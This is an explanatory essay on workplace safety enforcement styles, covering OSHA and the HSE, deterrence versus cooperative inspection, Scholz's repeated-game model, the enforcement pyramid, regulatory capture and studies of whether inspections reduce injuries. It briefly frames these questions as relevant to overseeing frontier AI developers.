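# Enforcement Styles in Workplace Safety and the Division of Oversight over AI Developers

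## How do workplace safety regulators work, and what is an enforcement style?

Workplace safety law requires employers to protect people from death, injury and illness at work, and public agencies enforce it. Their inspectors visit factories, building sites and warehouses, check for violations, and decide how to respond. Inspectors with similar legal powers respond very differently. Some record every violation and fine the employer for it, while others explain the problem, ask for a repair and return a month later to check. Social scientists have studied these approaches, which they call enforcement styles, since around 1980, and have tried to find out whether the choice of style affects how many people get hurt.

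A related problem is deciding which agency should enforce what, since one firm often answers to several agencies with different powers and habits. This problem now arises for frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. There are only a handful, and several agencies, most of them older than the technology, have some legal authority over each.

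### The working parts

Regulators begin with standards, each a binding rule about one hazard, such as how much silica dust the air in a workshop may hold or when a roofer must wear a harness. The American standard on machine guarding requires employers to fit a guard or other device that keeps hands and clothing out of moving parts. It was among the ten standards that federal inspectors most often cited employers for breaking in fiscal 2024, according to *Commonly Used Statistics* from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US federal agency for workplace safety.

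No rulebook covers every hazard, so lawmakers add a general duty. In the United States, the general duty clause requires employers to keep the workplace free of recognised hazards that are likely to kill or seriously harm. In Britain, an employer must ensure the health and safety of employees "so far as is reasonably practicable". A general duty lets inspectors act on hazards that no standard covers, but employers cannot look up in advance exactly what it requires of them. The scope of the US clause is still in dispute. Seyfarth Shaw's *Report From Day 1 Of The 2026 ABA OSH Law Conference* (2026) covers a proposal to stop OSHA from using it in sports, entertainment and some journalism against hazards that cannot be removed without defeating the purpose of the activity.

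The regulator then has to inspect workplaces. According to OSHwiki, the online encyclopaedia of the European Union's workplace safety agency, the inspector reads up on the firm, walks the site, questions staff and safety representatives, reviews the risk assessments and engineering reports, and forms an opinion. Employers can fix some problems on the spot, but others require return visits over months.

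American inspectors need not announce their visits, and they follow no regular schedule for most private workplaces. OSHA made 30,273 inspections in fiscal 2025, according to its *current enforcement summary*. Of these, 16,311 were "unprogrammed", mostly prompted by a complaint, injury, death or referral. The other 13,962 were "programmed", meaning that OSHA picked the industry or operation because of its known dangers. A plant that nobody complains about can go a long time without a visit. In the spring of 2026, two workers died in a chemical reaction at a refinery near Charleston, West Virginia. OSHA had cited the site in 2018 and had not inspected it again before the accident, WTOP News reported in *OSHA has 6 inspectors to keep 60,000 West Virginia workplaces safe* (2026).

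A citation is the written notice OSHA issues when an inspector finds a violation. It names the standard or duty violated, classifies the violation, sets a date for correction and usually carries a proposed penalty. A violation is serious if the employer knew, or could have known, of a substantial probability of death or serious injury. Wilful and repeated violations rank above serious ones, and many minor violations rank below them. The employer can contest the citation before an independent commission.

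OSHA's penalties have historically been small. The 1970 Act that created the agency capped them at $1,000 for a serious violation and $10,000 for a wilful or repeated one, though Congress has since raised both caps. The average fine for a serious violation between 1973 and 1985 was $263.05, according to Charles Noble's history of the agency, *Liberalism at Work*.

Inspectors can also order an employer to correct a hazard or stop work. In the EU, according to OSHwiki, an improvement notice lists what the employer must fix and by when. A prohibition notice suspends an activity or a whole site, so a table saw might have to stay off until it has a guard. Employers can also face fines and, rarely, prosecution. British inspectors can serve both kinds of notice themselves. Federal OSHA inspectors can set a correction date in a citation, but if an employer refuses to stop dangerous work, the agency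 has to ask a court for an order.

### OSHA, the state plans and the HSE

Congress created OSHA through the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970. The agency covers most private employers, either directly or through a state plan, under which a state enforces workplace safety law instead of the federal agency. OSHA approves these plans on the condition that they are at least as effective as its own programme. California has a state plan, for example, while West Virginia does not. The choice matters most to state and local government workers, whom the Act protects only where a state plan exists, according to OSHA's *Our Condolences* page. State inspectors also do a large share of the total work, making 43,471 inspections in fiscal 2015 compared with 35,820 by federal staff, according to an older edition of OSHA's *Commonly Used Statistics*.

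Federal and state inspectors are few for the number of workplaces they cover. The Labor Department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, counted 846 federal inspectors in February 2024 and 736 in June 2025, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Worker Safety Agency Lost Scores of Inspectors Under Trump 2.0* (2026). OSHA expected that it and its state partners would have about 1,720 inspectors in 2026 for 144 million workers at 11.6 million worksites, or one for every 84,000 workers, according to a passage reprinted in SAFTENG's *OSHA faces significant challenges*. An undated OSHA page still gives older, more favorable figures of 1,850 inspectors and 8 million worksites. In West Virginia, six federal inspectors cover about 60,000 workplaces, and the union federation AFL-CIO, in a report quoted by WTOP News, calculates that they would need 186 years to visit each one once. This shows how few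 workplaces an inspector can reach, but it assumes that OSHA spreads visits evenly. OSHA is much more likely to visit a foundry with a record of injuries than a dentist's office.

Congress also limits inspections through a rider on OSHA's annual budget, which bars the agency from most inspections of small employers in low-risk industries. In September 2026 the inspector general warned that OSHA might have made nearly 500 such inspections in 14 months. OSHA reviewed 27 of the files, found four that met no exception, and attributed the other 23 to coding errors, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Inspector General Flags OSHA Data Gaps and Mine Emergency Readiness* (2026). The inspector general had earlier found that, on average, 59% of establishments failed to submit required annual injury reports between 2016 and 2020. OSHA therefore lacks reliable records of the workplaces it cannot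 visit, which are the majority.

Britain has had workplace inspectors since 1833. In 1972, a government review led by Lord Robens found that inspections were often brief and unproductive. Robens wanted inspectors to help firms build their own capacity to manage safety, and to save their attention for serious problems. After the review, Parliament passed the Health and Safety at Work Act in 1974, which created the present agency, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). *Regulatory inspection and the changing legitimacy of health and safety* (Almond and Esbester, 2018) traces the decline in inspections since then. The yearly number fell from 481,000 in 1975 to 246,000 in 1985, and in 2013–14 the HSE inspected 23,470 premises. The comparison is rough because the last figure counts premises rather than inspections, but the decline is clear. Ministers caused much of the later decline. After a 2005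 Treasury review recommended fewer inspections across government, the HSE's inspection rate halved within about three years, and the coalition that took office in 2010 cut scheduled inspections by another third.

### What style covers and what it leaves out

Enforcement style is the way inspectors, or an agency as a whole, deal with firms. It covers how formally they proceed, how readily they threaten or punish, and how much they explain and bargain. People often confuse it with other features of a regulator, especially strictness.

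Regulators can enforce strict rules gently. In *Regulating America, Regulating Sweden* (1981), the political scientist Steven Kelman compared OSHA with its Swedish counterpart and found the two countries' safety rules about equally protective. But American inspectors routinely cited and fined employers, while Swedish inspectors discussed the problem with the manager and the workers' safety steward, left a written notice of what needed fixing, and almost never sought a punishment.

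Enforcement style is also separate from how often inspectors visit. OSHA's inspections rose quickly through 1976, but Noble considers enforcement in those years mild because inspectors focused on trivial matters, imposed small fines and seldom went back to check. Inspections then fell by about a third while a new administration was trying to make the agency tougher.

The choice between detailed rules and broad principles is harder to separate from enforcement style. An inspector can enforce a precise rule patiently, as the Swedes did, or punish a breach of a general duty severely. But the form of the law still influences style. A detailed standard gives the inspector specific requirements to check, while a duty to do what is "reasonably practicable" more or less forces the inspector and employer to discuss what is practicable in that workplace.

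### One unguarded machine

An example makes the main classifications of enforcement style easier to tell apart. Suppose a packaging plant with sixty employees has a machine whose steel rollers draw in sheets of card. The crew took the guard off to clear jams and never put it back, but so far nobody has lost a finger.

In 1984, the American sociologist Albert Reiss distinguished two styles of enforcement. In deterrence law enforcement, officials look for violations, work out who is responsible, and punish them to discourage them and others from further violations. In compliance law enforcement, officials try to bring about the conditions the law requires, and having to punish somebody means that their efforts have failed. The same year, the British scholar Keith Hawkins published a study of the officers who policed water pollution in England, and they overwhelmingly used the compliance style.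 They negotiated for months and prosecuted rarely, chiefly when a polluter had also behaved badly. The two approaches are now usually called deterrence-based and cooperative enforcement. *Regulation and Regulatory Processes*, a survey of the field by Coglianese and Kagan (2007), describes them as a legal process, in which violations must be punished, and a social process, in which officials and managers solve a problem together.

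At the packaging plant, a deterrence-based inspector photographs the rollers, asks how long the guard has been off and who knew, and writes a serious citation with a fine. If the foreman bolts the guard back on while she is still there, she notes the repair but keeps the citation, because the violation has already happened. For a cooperative inspector, getting the guard repaired is the purpose of the visit. He asks why the card jams, suggests a hinged guard that cuts the power when it opens, and writes to the manager to confirm what they agreed.

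Hawkins argued in 1991, and OSHwiki repeats, that an inspector who never uses a sanction still has a deterrent effect simply by turning up, because the employer knows a sanction is possible. Even an inspector's advice therefore carries some implied threat, which is one reason researchers struggle to measure the effect of persuasion separately from that of punishment.

Eugene Bardach and Robert Kagan's *Going by the Book* (1982) starts from employers' complaints. It describes "regulatory unreasonableness", which arises when an inspector applies a sensible general rule to a case where it does little good. Suppose a machine's unguarded rollers run for one hour a month, behind a rail, and only the maintenance chief goes near them. An inspector who goes by the book cites the missing guard just as she would if the machine ran all day. Bardach and Kagan preferred an inspector who would let the guard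 wait and use the manager's goodwill to get quick action on the forklifts that reverse through a crowded loading bay.

Inspectors with this much discretion may use it badly. Some managers cut corners to save money, and an inspector may be gullible, overworked or under political pressure. Coglianese and Kagan accept that a cooperative agency can become dangerously lax. Because of these risks, advocacy groups tend to ask for specific rules and for field offices with little freedom to bend them.

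Bridget Hutter, a British sociologist who studied several inspectorates in the 1980s, found that cooperative inspectors differ a good deal. She called some persuasive and others insistent. Both kinds care more about getting the guard back on than about getting a conviction. The persuasive inspector explains, coaxes and returns, and accepts gradual progress, such as a quotation from the guard's manufacturer one month and an order the next. The insistent inspector sets a deadline. If the rollers are still open by then, she serves a notice, and she is ready to go to court after that.

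All these schemes place inspectors on a single scale from soft to hard. Peter May and Søren Winter argued in 2000, from a study of Danish officials who inspected farms for environmental violations, that one scale is not enough. They separated formality, meaning how closely an inspector keeps to rules and official procedure when dealing with people, from coercion, meaning how readily the inspector threatens or uses sanctions. An inspector can be high on one and low on the other. One inspector at the packaging plant goes through the whole checklist, quotes the clause on guarding and leaves a letter with a deadline, but does not mention penalties. Another carries no checklist and calls the manager by his first name, but tells him that the line will be shut by this afternoon if the guard is not on. It would be hard to rank the two on a single scale of strictness.

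The distinction between formality and coercion helps explain why two accounts of OSHA's first years seem to conflict. In *The Limits of OSHA Reform* (1979), Levin, a former Labor Department lawyer, described inspectors who cited every defect regardless of the employer's safety record and enforced the rules very rigidly. In *Liberalism at Work*, Noble described the same years as "voluntarism", his word for a policy of cooperating with employers and deferring to them. Both descriptions can fit the same agency, because issuing many minor citations with tiny fines and few return visits is highly formal but hardly coercive. Levin and Noble both reported that employers found this enforcement maddening and unions found it too weak.

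Two dimensions may still be too few. Almond and Esbester, summarizing later research, list other ways that inspections vary, including intensity, discretion and the choice of priorities. Agencies seldom admit to a fixed position on any of these scales. Many claim a flexible style, punitive when necessary and helpful otherwise. The best-known model of this style is the enforcement pyramid, in which the regulator starts with persuasion and escalates to severe sanctions only if the firm does not respond.

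### Why agencies differ

Kagan has spent much of his career studying why some agencies punish firms while others try to persuade them. Coglianese and Kagan trace the variation to the design of the statute, the kind of firm, the political environment and the people politicians put in charge.

Some of the difference comes from the wording of the statutes. Under the American Act, an official who believes that an employer has broken the law "shall" issue a citation, whereas a British inspector "may" serve a notice. The American drafters also gave OSHA a hurried start. Levin recalls that it had four months to organise itself and had to quickly adopt several thousand safety guidelines that private bodies had written and had never meant to be binding. Its first inspectors had worked in obscurity, checking firms with government contracts, and had little practice at handling unwelcome visits tactfully.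 Inspectors also had strong motives to list many violations as proof of good work. Robens and the British Parliament, by contrast, designed their system around firms that would manage their own risks.

Regulators also adjust their style to the company. They tend to cooperate with large companies that have professional compliance staff and a reputation to protect, and to be more legalistic with small, struggling firms that are little known to the public and have more reason to cheat. A serious accident or newspaper exposé can override this pattern, because an agency blamed for laxity comes under pressure to punish.

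Politics affects enforcement through national culture and, in OSHA's case, through labour relations as well. Coglianese and Kagan argue that Americans on the left and right both fear that their opponents will capture the agencies, so both insist on detailed rules, formal procedures and court review. An official caught between them is safest with a strong record of citations. Levin pointed out that OSHA, unlike an environmental agency, regulates what goes on inside a plant, so any inspection can tip the balance between management and workers. A union that is not allowed to strike can ask for an inspector instead. He thought the agency had inherited the whole history of distrust between the two sides.

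Enforcement also varies with the party in power. According to Coglianese and Kagan, John Scholz and Feng Heng Wei found that workplace safety officials imposed larger and more frequent penalties in states with Democratic governors and legislatures than in Republican states. Congress has sometimes dictated enforcement style directly. A 1976 budget rider barred OSHA from fining any employer with fewer than eleven minor violations in an inspection.

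Leadership can change an agency's enforcement style faster than these other influences. Noble recounts that George Guenther, OSHA's head under President Nixon, offered to tailor the agency's policy to industry's concerns to help raise money for the 1972 campaign. Eula Bingham, who ran OSHA under President Carter, said that Congress had not created it to mediate between labour and management, and under her the agency pressed much harder on health hazards. Bloomberg Law's *Trump's Workplace Safety Chief Calls New Inspectors Top Priority* (2026) reports that the present head, David Keeling, wants to fill 180 vacant inspector posts as part of an effort to balance enforcement with industry cooperation.

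It is harder than OSHA's critics suggest to tell whether its style has already changed under the second Trump administration. In a letter quoted in Jones Walker's *Fewer OSHA Inspections Causing Alarm*, a group of Democratic senators compared April to September 2025 with the same months of 2024 and found 20% fewer inspections and 42% fewer wilful violations. The drop in inspections is weak evidence of a change in style, since the agency had lost many of its inspectors. The drop in wilful violations is better evidence, because the two figures together imply that inspectors found over a quarter fewer of them per inspection. Inspectors may have become more lenient in how they classify what they see, but it is equally possible that they went to different workplaces.

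An agency may have a lasting disposition towards the firms it regulates that outlives individual inspectors and changes of administration. This could be called its regulatory character, though the term is not established in research on enforcement, and the evidence that agencies have one is mixed. Levin came close to the idea when he wrote that OSHA had developed a "carapace" within seven years, a hardened set of outlooks, procedures and allies that Carter's appointees could weaken but not remove. Noble was more struck by how completely OSHA's approach changed when control of the White House did. Almond and Esbester warn against treating regulatory approaches as having fixed characters, since the HSE has claimed for decades to inspect according to risk, but what that meant in practice changed with the government.

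Levin's and Noble's accounts are easier to reconcile than they look, at least for OSHA's first decade. Penalties and enforcement zeal rose and fell with the administration, while the written citation, the detailed standard and the list of defects remained as the 1970 Act had established them.

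## When does cooperation work better than strict enforcement?

Many of the OSHA inspectors whom Bardach and Kagan interviewed for *Going by the Book* could remember a firm that had cooperated until the inspector began to trust it, then quietly stopped complying. Managers complained about inspectors who insisted on an expensive fix for a tiny risk. Scholz (1984), in *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*, traced both complaints to the same problem. A firm and an agency can both gain from cooperating, but each has reason to fear that the other will take advantage.

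### Enforcement as a repeated game

Scholz, a political scientist, started from two air pollution cases in California. In one district, a firm and the local agency agreed on production changes that cut emissions by more than the legally required scrubber would have, and at lower cost. In another, a firm fought a similar rule for years, then installed the smallest scrubber it legally could and ran it badly. From these cases he estimated what each side gets when both cooperate and when both fight. He made up plausible figures for the two mixed outcomes, in which one side exploits the other. The table gives the firm's yearly cost and the yearly cut in pollution.

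| | Agency is flexible | Agency goes by the book |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | $2 million; 100 tons | $4 million; 125 tons |
| Firm evades | $1 million; 50 tons | $3 million; 75 tons |

The firm saves $1 million by evading and the agency gains 25 tons by going by the book, whatever the other does. If they meet only once, the firm therefore evades, the agency goes by the book, and both do worse than if they had cooperated. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

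But the calculation changes because inspectors come back. Robert Axelrod, another political scientist, ran computer tournaments in which strategies for the prisoner's dilemma played each other for about 200 rounds at a time. The strategy that performed most reliably was a very simple one called tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. An agency that follows it is flexible with firms that complied last time and strict with those that did not. A persistent evader can exploit the agency only once, and an evader that reforms gets flexible treatment again almost immediately. The agency also benefits because firms can easily work out what will happen if they cheat.

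Whether a firm prefers to cooperate with such an agency depends on how much it cares about the future. Scholz measures this with a discount factor, the value today of a dollar expected next period, reduced further if there may be no next period. In the California example, a firm that always evades saves $1 million in the first period and pays an extra $1 million in every period after that, so cooperation is cheaper if the discount factor is above 0.5. Scholz estimates that a company paying 20% a year for its capital has a factor of about 0.8, so all but the most hard-pressed firms should cooperate. A firm close to bankruptcy has a much lower factor, because it cares little how the agency will treat it next year.

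Scholz defines cooperation as compliance beyond what a self-interested firm would offer an agency bent on punishment, and he assumes no goodwill on either side. This lets him explain a guess that Chester Bowles based on his experience of American price controls in the Second World War. Bowles thought that about 20% of firms would obey any rule, 5% would always try to evade it, and the other 75% would obey as long as the threat to the 5% was convincing. In Scholz's account, the 75% need not be especially public-spirited, because cooperating is in their interest, provided the agency really does punish evaders.

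The threshold depends on what cooperative firms get in return. In another hypothetical example, Scholz starts with a threshold of 0.67. If the agency lets cooperative firms use methods that cost 10% less, the threshold falls to 0.23. If inspectors instead become better at getting improvements from cooperative firms but no better at catching evaders, it rises to 0.92, because freedom from close supervision was a large part of the reward for cooperating. Raising all fines by the same amount has no effect in this model. The agency has to widen the difference between how it treats cooperators and evaders.

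### Violations that are hard to see

Scholz's basic model assumes that each side learns by the end of the period what the other side did. That is nearly true of a missing machine guard, which anyone walking past can see, but not of the dust workers breathed last month, unless somebody measured it. The following example, with invented payoffs, shows how much this assumption matters.

Suppose a firm earns 5 in each period when it evades a lenient agency, 3 when both sides cooperate, and 1 when it evades a strict agency. The agency starts lenient. If the firm evades, the agency finds out with probability q and becomes permanently strict. Let d be the firm's discount factor.

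A firm that evades for one period gains 2, because it earns 5 instead of 3. With probability q the agency catches it, and it then earns 1 instead of 3 in every later period. Losing 2 in every later period has a present value of 2d + 2d² + 2d³ and so on, which adds up to 2d/(1 − d). Cooperation holds if the expected loss is at least as large as the gain:

q × 2d/(1 − d) ≥ 2

Multiplying both sides by (1 − d) gives 2qd ≥ 2 − 2d, which rearranges to

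d ≥ 2/(2 + 2q)

The firm faces the same choice in every period until the agency catches it, so continuing to evade benefits the firm under the same condition as evading once.

If the agency always detects evasion (q = 1), a firm needs a discount factor of at least 0.50 to cooperate. If the agency detects one evasion in ten, the firm needs at least 0.91. A firm with a discount factor of 0.8 would cooperate in the first case and cheat in the second. It would cooperate only if it expected the agency to catch at least a quarter of evasions. The same inspector, using the same patient style with the same manager, could therefore succeed on machine guards, where evasion is easier to detect, and fail on dust, where it is harder.

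An agency could try to make up for poor detection with heavier punishment. With these payoffs and a q of 0.1, bringing the threshold back to 0.50 would require strict treatment that makes the firm lose 17 in every period instead of earning 1. Many firms would close rather than take that loss.

The illustration already favors the agency by assuming it would stay strict with a firm for good, which few agencies would do. Scholz calls this policy a "trigger strategy" and points out that a firm on a permanent blacklist has no reason to reform. But if the agency forgives sooner, the firm has less to lose from being caught, so the agency needs a better chance of catching it.

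Scholz treats hidden violations as a delay in detection. If an agency needs two years instead of one to learn what a firm did, a yearly discount factor of 0.8 becomes 0.64. He thought this kind of uncertainty helped explain why OSHA was less cooperative than older agencies. Bardach and Kagan had counted 1,515 sites per OSHA inspector, against 77 in the food processing division of the Food and Drug Administration and 63 for California's milk and dairy inspectors. OSHA's figures for 2026 work out to roughly 6,700 worksites per inspector, although the two counts may not be comparable.

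### The enforcement pyramid

John Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist, reached a similar policy by watching inspections and interviewing executives in coal mining, pharmaceuticals and nursing homes. Some managers did costly things that no inspector could have forced them to do, and told him they did so because it was the law or was best for the residents. Others took advantage of any inspector who trusted them. Punishing everyone from the start would insult the willing managers and teach them to resist, while endless persuasion would reward the cheats. Braithwaite wrote in 1990 that he and Scholz had made contrary assumptions about human motives but had both come to favour regulation that is "contingently tough and forgiving".

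He and the American legal scholar Ian Ayres then replaced Scholz's two settings, lenient and strict, with a series of increasingly severe responses, which Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) call the enforcement pyramid in *Responsive Regulation*. At the packaging plant with the missing guard, the inspector would begin by explaining the danger and asking the manager to put the guard back. If the rollers were still unguarded when she returned, the agency would send a warning letter. Continued refusal would lead to a civil fine, then a criminal prosecution, then an order closing the plant or suspending its licence for a time, and finally the permanent loss of the licence. The pyramid is widest at the bottom because they expect most cases to end in persuasion and hardly any in closure. If the firm complies, the agency returns to milder responses.

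Each level of enforcement addresses a different reason for breaking the law. Persuasion may be enough for a manager who did not know about the danger or who wants to do the right thing. Fines and prosecution give a manager who weighs costs a reason to comply. Regulators can close a plant to prevent injuries when the firm responds to neither persuasion nor penalties, or when its offence is so profitable that no fine would outweigh the gain.

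An agency whose only sanction is drastic has little leverage, because firms know it will rarely use it. Ayres and Braithwaite give the example of a broadcasting regulator whose only effective power is to take a television station off the air. The public would not accept that for a minor breach, so the station can safely ignore the threat. Intermediate sanctions also make stalling less attractive. The political scientists Langbein and Kerwin had shown that a firm can gain by holding out even when complying would be worth the cost, because delay postpones the expense and may win concessions. A fine that grows while the firm negotiates removes that advantage.

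Ayres and Braithwaite propose a similar pyramid for whole industries. An industry starts with self-regulation. If that fails, the government moves to enforced self-regulation, in which each firm writes its own rules, and the government approves them and enforces them if the firm does not. If that fails too, the government imposes ordinary rules with discretion over punishment, and then rules with automatic punishment. This threat gives trade associations a reason to discipline members whose cheating could bring harsher regulation on everybody.

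### What the pyramid needs

The pyramid depends on repeated contact, because a firm that will never meet the inspector again has nothing to gain from her goodwill. Ayres and Braithwaite concede that persuasion will fail against a profit-seeking firm in a single encounter, such as when a foreign trader cheats customs once. They add that even then, governments can afford automatic punishment only for serious offences.

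Cooperation also depends on the agency being able to discover violations, for the reasons given in the worked example, and enforcement style can affect what it discovers. Ayres and Braithwaite report that inspectors who behave like tough law enforcers learn little, while friendly ones hear a great deal. Braithwaite often saw a mine's safety director take the inspector aside, describe a hazard that head office would not pay to fix, and point him to the files that proved it. A cooperative style can therefore make detection more likely if someone inside the firm wants the problem fixed. But employees have less reason to talk to an agency that never acts on what it hears.

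Firms also need to believe that the agency will use severe sanctions if it has to. Ayres and Braithwaite thought OSHA did the opposite of what was needed. It annoyed employers with "flea-bite fines" at nearly every visit and had no frightening sanction in reserve. OSHA's penalties have risen since then, but the agency still lacks the most severe sanctions in their enforcement pyramid, since it does not license ordinary employers and cannot stop dangerous work without a court order.

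Ayres and Braithwaite offer weak evidence for the value of a big threat. In an earlier study of 96 Australian regulators, Braithwaite and Peter Grabosky found that some had enormous powers but almost never used them. The central bank could take over other banks, for example, and the oil and gas regulators could stop production on a rig. Ayres and Braithwaite call such agencies "benign big guns", but they admit that the study could not measure whether these agencies achieved their goals. An agency might leave its powers unused because firms fear them and behave, or because it has grown too close to the firms, and a count of prosecutions would look much the same in either case.

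Some agencies bluff when their penalties are weak. The English water pollution officers in Hawkins's study could threaten only trivial fines, so they played up the humiliation of appearing in court. Ayres and Braithwaite doubted that bluffing would work for long in the United States, where firms are more willing to test an agency's powers in court.

### The dispute over persuasion and capture

Pearce and Tombs (1990), in *Ideology, Hegemony, and Empiricism*, criticised the idea that corporate offences need gentler treatment than other crimes. Defenders of this idea had argued that firms are "political citizens" rather than "amoral calculators", and that because they break the law more often through incompetence than by design, regulators should advise them more than police them. Pearce and Tombs found this unconvincing both as logic and as an account of how companies behave. They wanted an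 effective enforcement strategy and a legal framework for deciding when a corporation is criminally responsible.

Hawkins (1990) replied in *Compliance Strategy, Prosecution Policy, and Aunt Sally* that firms commit vast numbers of violations, many of which most people would regard as minor, and that agencies have few resources. He argued that agencies therefore cannot avoid using some discretion, and that no single strategy gets every firm to comply. He replied again the following year in *Enforcing regulation*.

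Hawkins is right that an agency cannot prosecute everything, but limited resources are not a reason to be lenient about the violations that maim people. Police forces also have to choose their cases, and they still treat burglary as a crime rather than an occasion for advice. Scholz's model makes part of the dispute unnecessary, because Scholz assumes that firms are exactly the amoral calculators Pearce and Tombs describe and still finds that cooperation can be the better policy, as long as firms are penalized for evasion. If Pearce and Tombs are right about firms, they have a strong argument against persuasion alone but a much weaker one against the pyramid.

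Later defenders of deterrence have moved some way towards the pyramid. Rechtschaffen (2000), writing about American environmental law, argued for keeping deterrence at the centre of enforcement while adding more help with compliance, more flexible penalties and mandatory disclosure. He would use many of the same tools as Ayres and Braithwaite, and differs from them mainly over what a firm should expect when an inspector first finds a violation.

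Capture, in which an agency serves the firms it regulates at the public's expense, is a harder problem for the pyramid. In Scholz's California example, if going easy on firms brought the agency political support that it valued as highly as 26 tons of pollution, it would do better by being flexible whatever the firms did, and the firms would then do better by evading. Scholz calls this outcome, where inspectors never punish and firms never comply, the enforcement equivalent of capture.

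The conditions that favour cooperation also make capture more likely. In the study of 96 agencies, Grabosky and Braithwaite found that a regulator was less likely to prosecute if it dealt with few firms in a single industry, sent the same inspectors back to the same companies, and hired many of them from that industry. This pattern is consistent with repeated contact building either productive trust or improper friendships. The usual precautions against capture, such as rotating inspectors and limiting their discretion, weaken the relationships that cooperation needs.

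Ayres and Braithwaite propose tripartism, which makes a public interest group, such as the trade union in a factory, a full third party to enforcement. The group could act directly against a firm, or against an agency that let violations pass. The group could be captured too, so Ayres and Braithwaite want rival groups to be able to challenge it for the role.

The asbestos mine at Baryulgil in New South Wales shows how badly persuasion can fail when enforcement doesn't back it up. In 1977 a radio journalist visited the mine and reported that unrecorded asbestos disease appeared to be widespread in the local Aboriginal community. Later investigations found that the owners had failed in their duties as employers and that government agencies had neither monitored dust adequately nor responded effectively, according to a 1989 chapter catalogued under "Cunningham", apparently a misspelling of Gunningham.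 According to *Managing Regulatory Capture in Mine Safety Inspection*, an article in the mining trade journal AMSJ, the Australian legal scholar Neil Gunningham criticised the inspectorate in 1987 for an extreme form of "advise and persuade" that let it avoid conflict.

In *Regulation and the Role of Trust*, Gunningham (2009) described the strategy of the state's mines inspectorate in the 1980s as "negotiated non-compliance". Inspectors and managers maintained a relationship, but the inspectors did not enforce the law. He also notes that mines can expect many inspections a year, which makes trust central to the relationship, so the failure was probably not due to too few visits. Supporters of the pyramid can fairly reply that an inspectorate that never goes beyond advice is not using the pyramid. But they would still need to explain how to keep an agency from getting stuck at the advice stage,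 and the hazard at Baryulgil could be detected only by measurement.

Steve Tombs and David Whyte made a related charge about Britain in *Regulatory Surrender* (2010). They argued that inspections and prosecutions had fallen so far that enforcement of safety law was collapsing, and they blamed a political consensus in favour of lighter regulation. Inspections clearly did fall. In the worked example, this means a lower q, and a firm that used to cooperate may no longer gain by doing so.

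Ayres and Braithwaite had warned that removing the severest penalties from the top of the pyramid would make persuasion less likely to succeed, and their theory does not recommend fewer inspections. Tombs and Whyte's criticism therefore applies more to the governments that cut inspections than to the theory. But an agency that mostly gives advice may have trouble showing its value when ministers want to save money, because it has few enforcement cases to cite.

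Robert Baldwin and Julia Black raised the practical objection in *Really Responsive Regulation* (2008) that inspectors often cannot tell why a firm has broken the law. It may be defiant, confused, short of money or badly organised, and different managers in one company may have different reasons. An agency that misreads the firm may threaten people who need help, or go on helping people who are cheating.

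Ayres and Braithwaite describe nursing home managers who cared about both their residents and money, in proportions that sometimes changed from one month to the next. They argue that an inspector does not need to know a manager's motives in advance, because she can try persuasion and see how the manager responds. This works if she can observe the response and the delay is tolerable. She may be able to give a manager a month to replace a missing guard on a slow machine, but not to fix a leak that could poison a town. In the case of the leak, an agency that insisted on starting at the bottom of the enforcement pyramid, with persuasion, would endanger the people it protects.

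People may also interpret the same escalation differently. *Consequences of tit-for-tat enforcement* (2019) hypothesizes that tit-for-tat enforcement works best where the regulator has a lasting ability to align the law and the moral views of the people it regulates. Firms that consider a rule arbitrary may see a fine as bullying and resist more. This fits Braithwaite's interviews, but it remains a hypothesis.

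Vibeke Nielsen and Christine Parker tried to test the theory in *Testing Responsive Regulation in Regulatory Enforcement* (2009), and found partial support for it in a survey of Australian businesses about their dealings with the national competition and consumer regulator. The survey is limited evidence for workplace safety because firms may not describe their own treatment and compliance accurately, and because a competition regulator deals with well-advised companies over conduct such as price fixing. On the *Responsive Regulation* page of his website, Braithwaite lists later studies as evidence that the approach is effective, including a 2016 review of research on deterring corporate crime. Most of this work concerns corporate law-breaking in general, so the case for using the pyramid in factories and on building sites has to rest on injury records.

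## Do inspections, penalties and enforcement style reduce injuries?

Researchers have tried since the 1970s to measure what safety inspections achieve. Most have studied whether injuries fall after an inspection or a fine. Few have studied whether the inspector's manner matters, although the dispute between persuasion and punishment is mostly about manner. Both kinds of research are difficult because agencies do not choose firms at random.

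Many OSHA inspections follow a death, an injury or a complaint, so inspected plants tend to have more injuries than other plants, and a simple comparison could suggest that inspections cause injuries. Comparing a plant with its own past can instead make inspections look more effective than they are. Suppose a foundry that averages ten injuries a year has eighteen in an unlucky year. A worker complains, an inspector comes, and the next year the foundry has ten again. The inspection appears to have prevented eight injuries, although the number would probably have fallen without it.

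### Fines and managers' attention

In *A Behavioral Approach to Compliance*, Gray and Scholz (1989) matched the injury records of 6,842 American manufacturing plants from 1979 to 1985 with OSHA's records of inspections and penalties. They wanted to separate specific deterrence, the effect of an inspection or penalty on the firm that received it, from general deterrence, the effect of expected inspections and penalties on firms in general.

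In the usual economic model, general deterrence does nearly all the work. A firm chooses its safety spending, S, to keep the sum of three costs as low as possible:

C × a(S) + p(S) + S

Here a(S) is the number of injuries the firm expects if it spends S on safety, C is what each injury costs it, and p(S) is the amount it expects to pay in fines. Both a and p fall as S rises. The firm keeps spending until the last dollar saves one dollar in injury costs and fines combined. Suppose an injury costs the firm $10,000. Without fines, it will pay up to $10,000 to prevent one. If each dollar spent on safety also cuts its expected fines by 20 cents, that dollar has a net cost of 80 cents, and the firm will pay up to $12,500 to prevent an injury.

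A firm in this model already knows how likely a fine is. An inspection makes it correct the hazards cited, but changes its general safety effort only if it learns that it had misjudged the likelihood of a fine. Gray and Scholz doubted that managers calculate like this. They assumed that managers deal with whichever problem looks worst, so an inspection makes safety a higher priority for a while. If so, injuries should fall at the inspected plant, tougher enforcement should take several years to have its full effect, and plants should tend to improve by themselves after a bad year. They found all three patterns in the data. Plants also responded differently to a higher chance of a penalty than to a larger penalty, whereas a firm that cared only about the expected cost would respond to both in the same way.

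Gray and Scholz estimated in 1989 that 10% more inspections with penalties would cut accidents by 2%. In *OSHA enforcement and workplace injuries*, Scholz and Gray (1990) estimated that 10% more enforcement would cut injuries by about 1%. The average plant in the sample had roughly 36 injuries a year that cost working days, so either effect would prevent less than one such injury per plant per year.

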